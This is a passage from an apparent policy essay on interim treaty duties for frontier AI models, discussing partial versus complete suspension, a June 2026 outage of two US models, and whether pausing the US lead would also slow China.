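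Strict duties also do harm when the alarm is false. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) opens with two leading American models that were unavailable worldwide for 18 days in June 2026 because of the US government, and argues for intermediate steps. Interim duties could be such a step if they stopped the uses that would give the host a lasting advantage but let existing customers keep a restricted version. If a model could do serious harm even in restricted use, the treaty would have to require its complete suspension, and a short deadline would matter even more.

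A pause may also set the leading country back less than it fears. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) argues that slowing American companies would slow Chinese ones too, because the American models they could learn from and the technology they could steal would be less advanced. This effect depends on the United States staying ahead, and it does nothing to reassure China. For both countries, the safer protection against delay is to make the interim duties easy to check. Inspectors can confirm that a model is no longer on public sale much more easily than that its developer has stopped using it in private.
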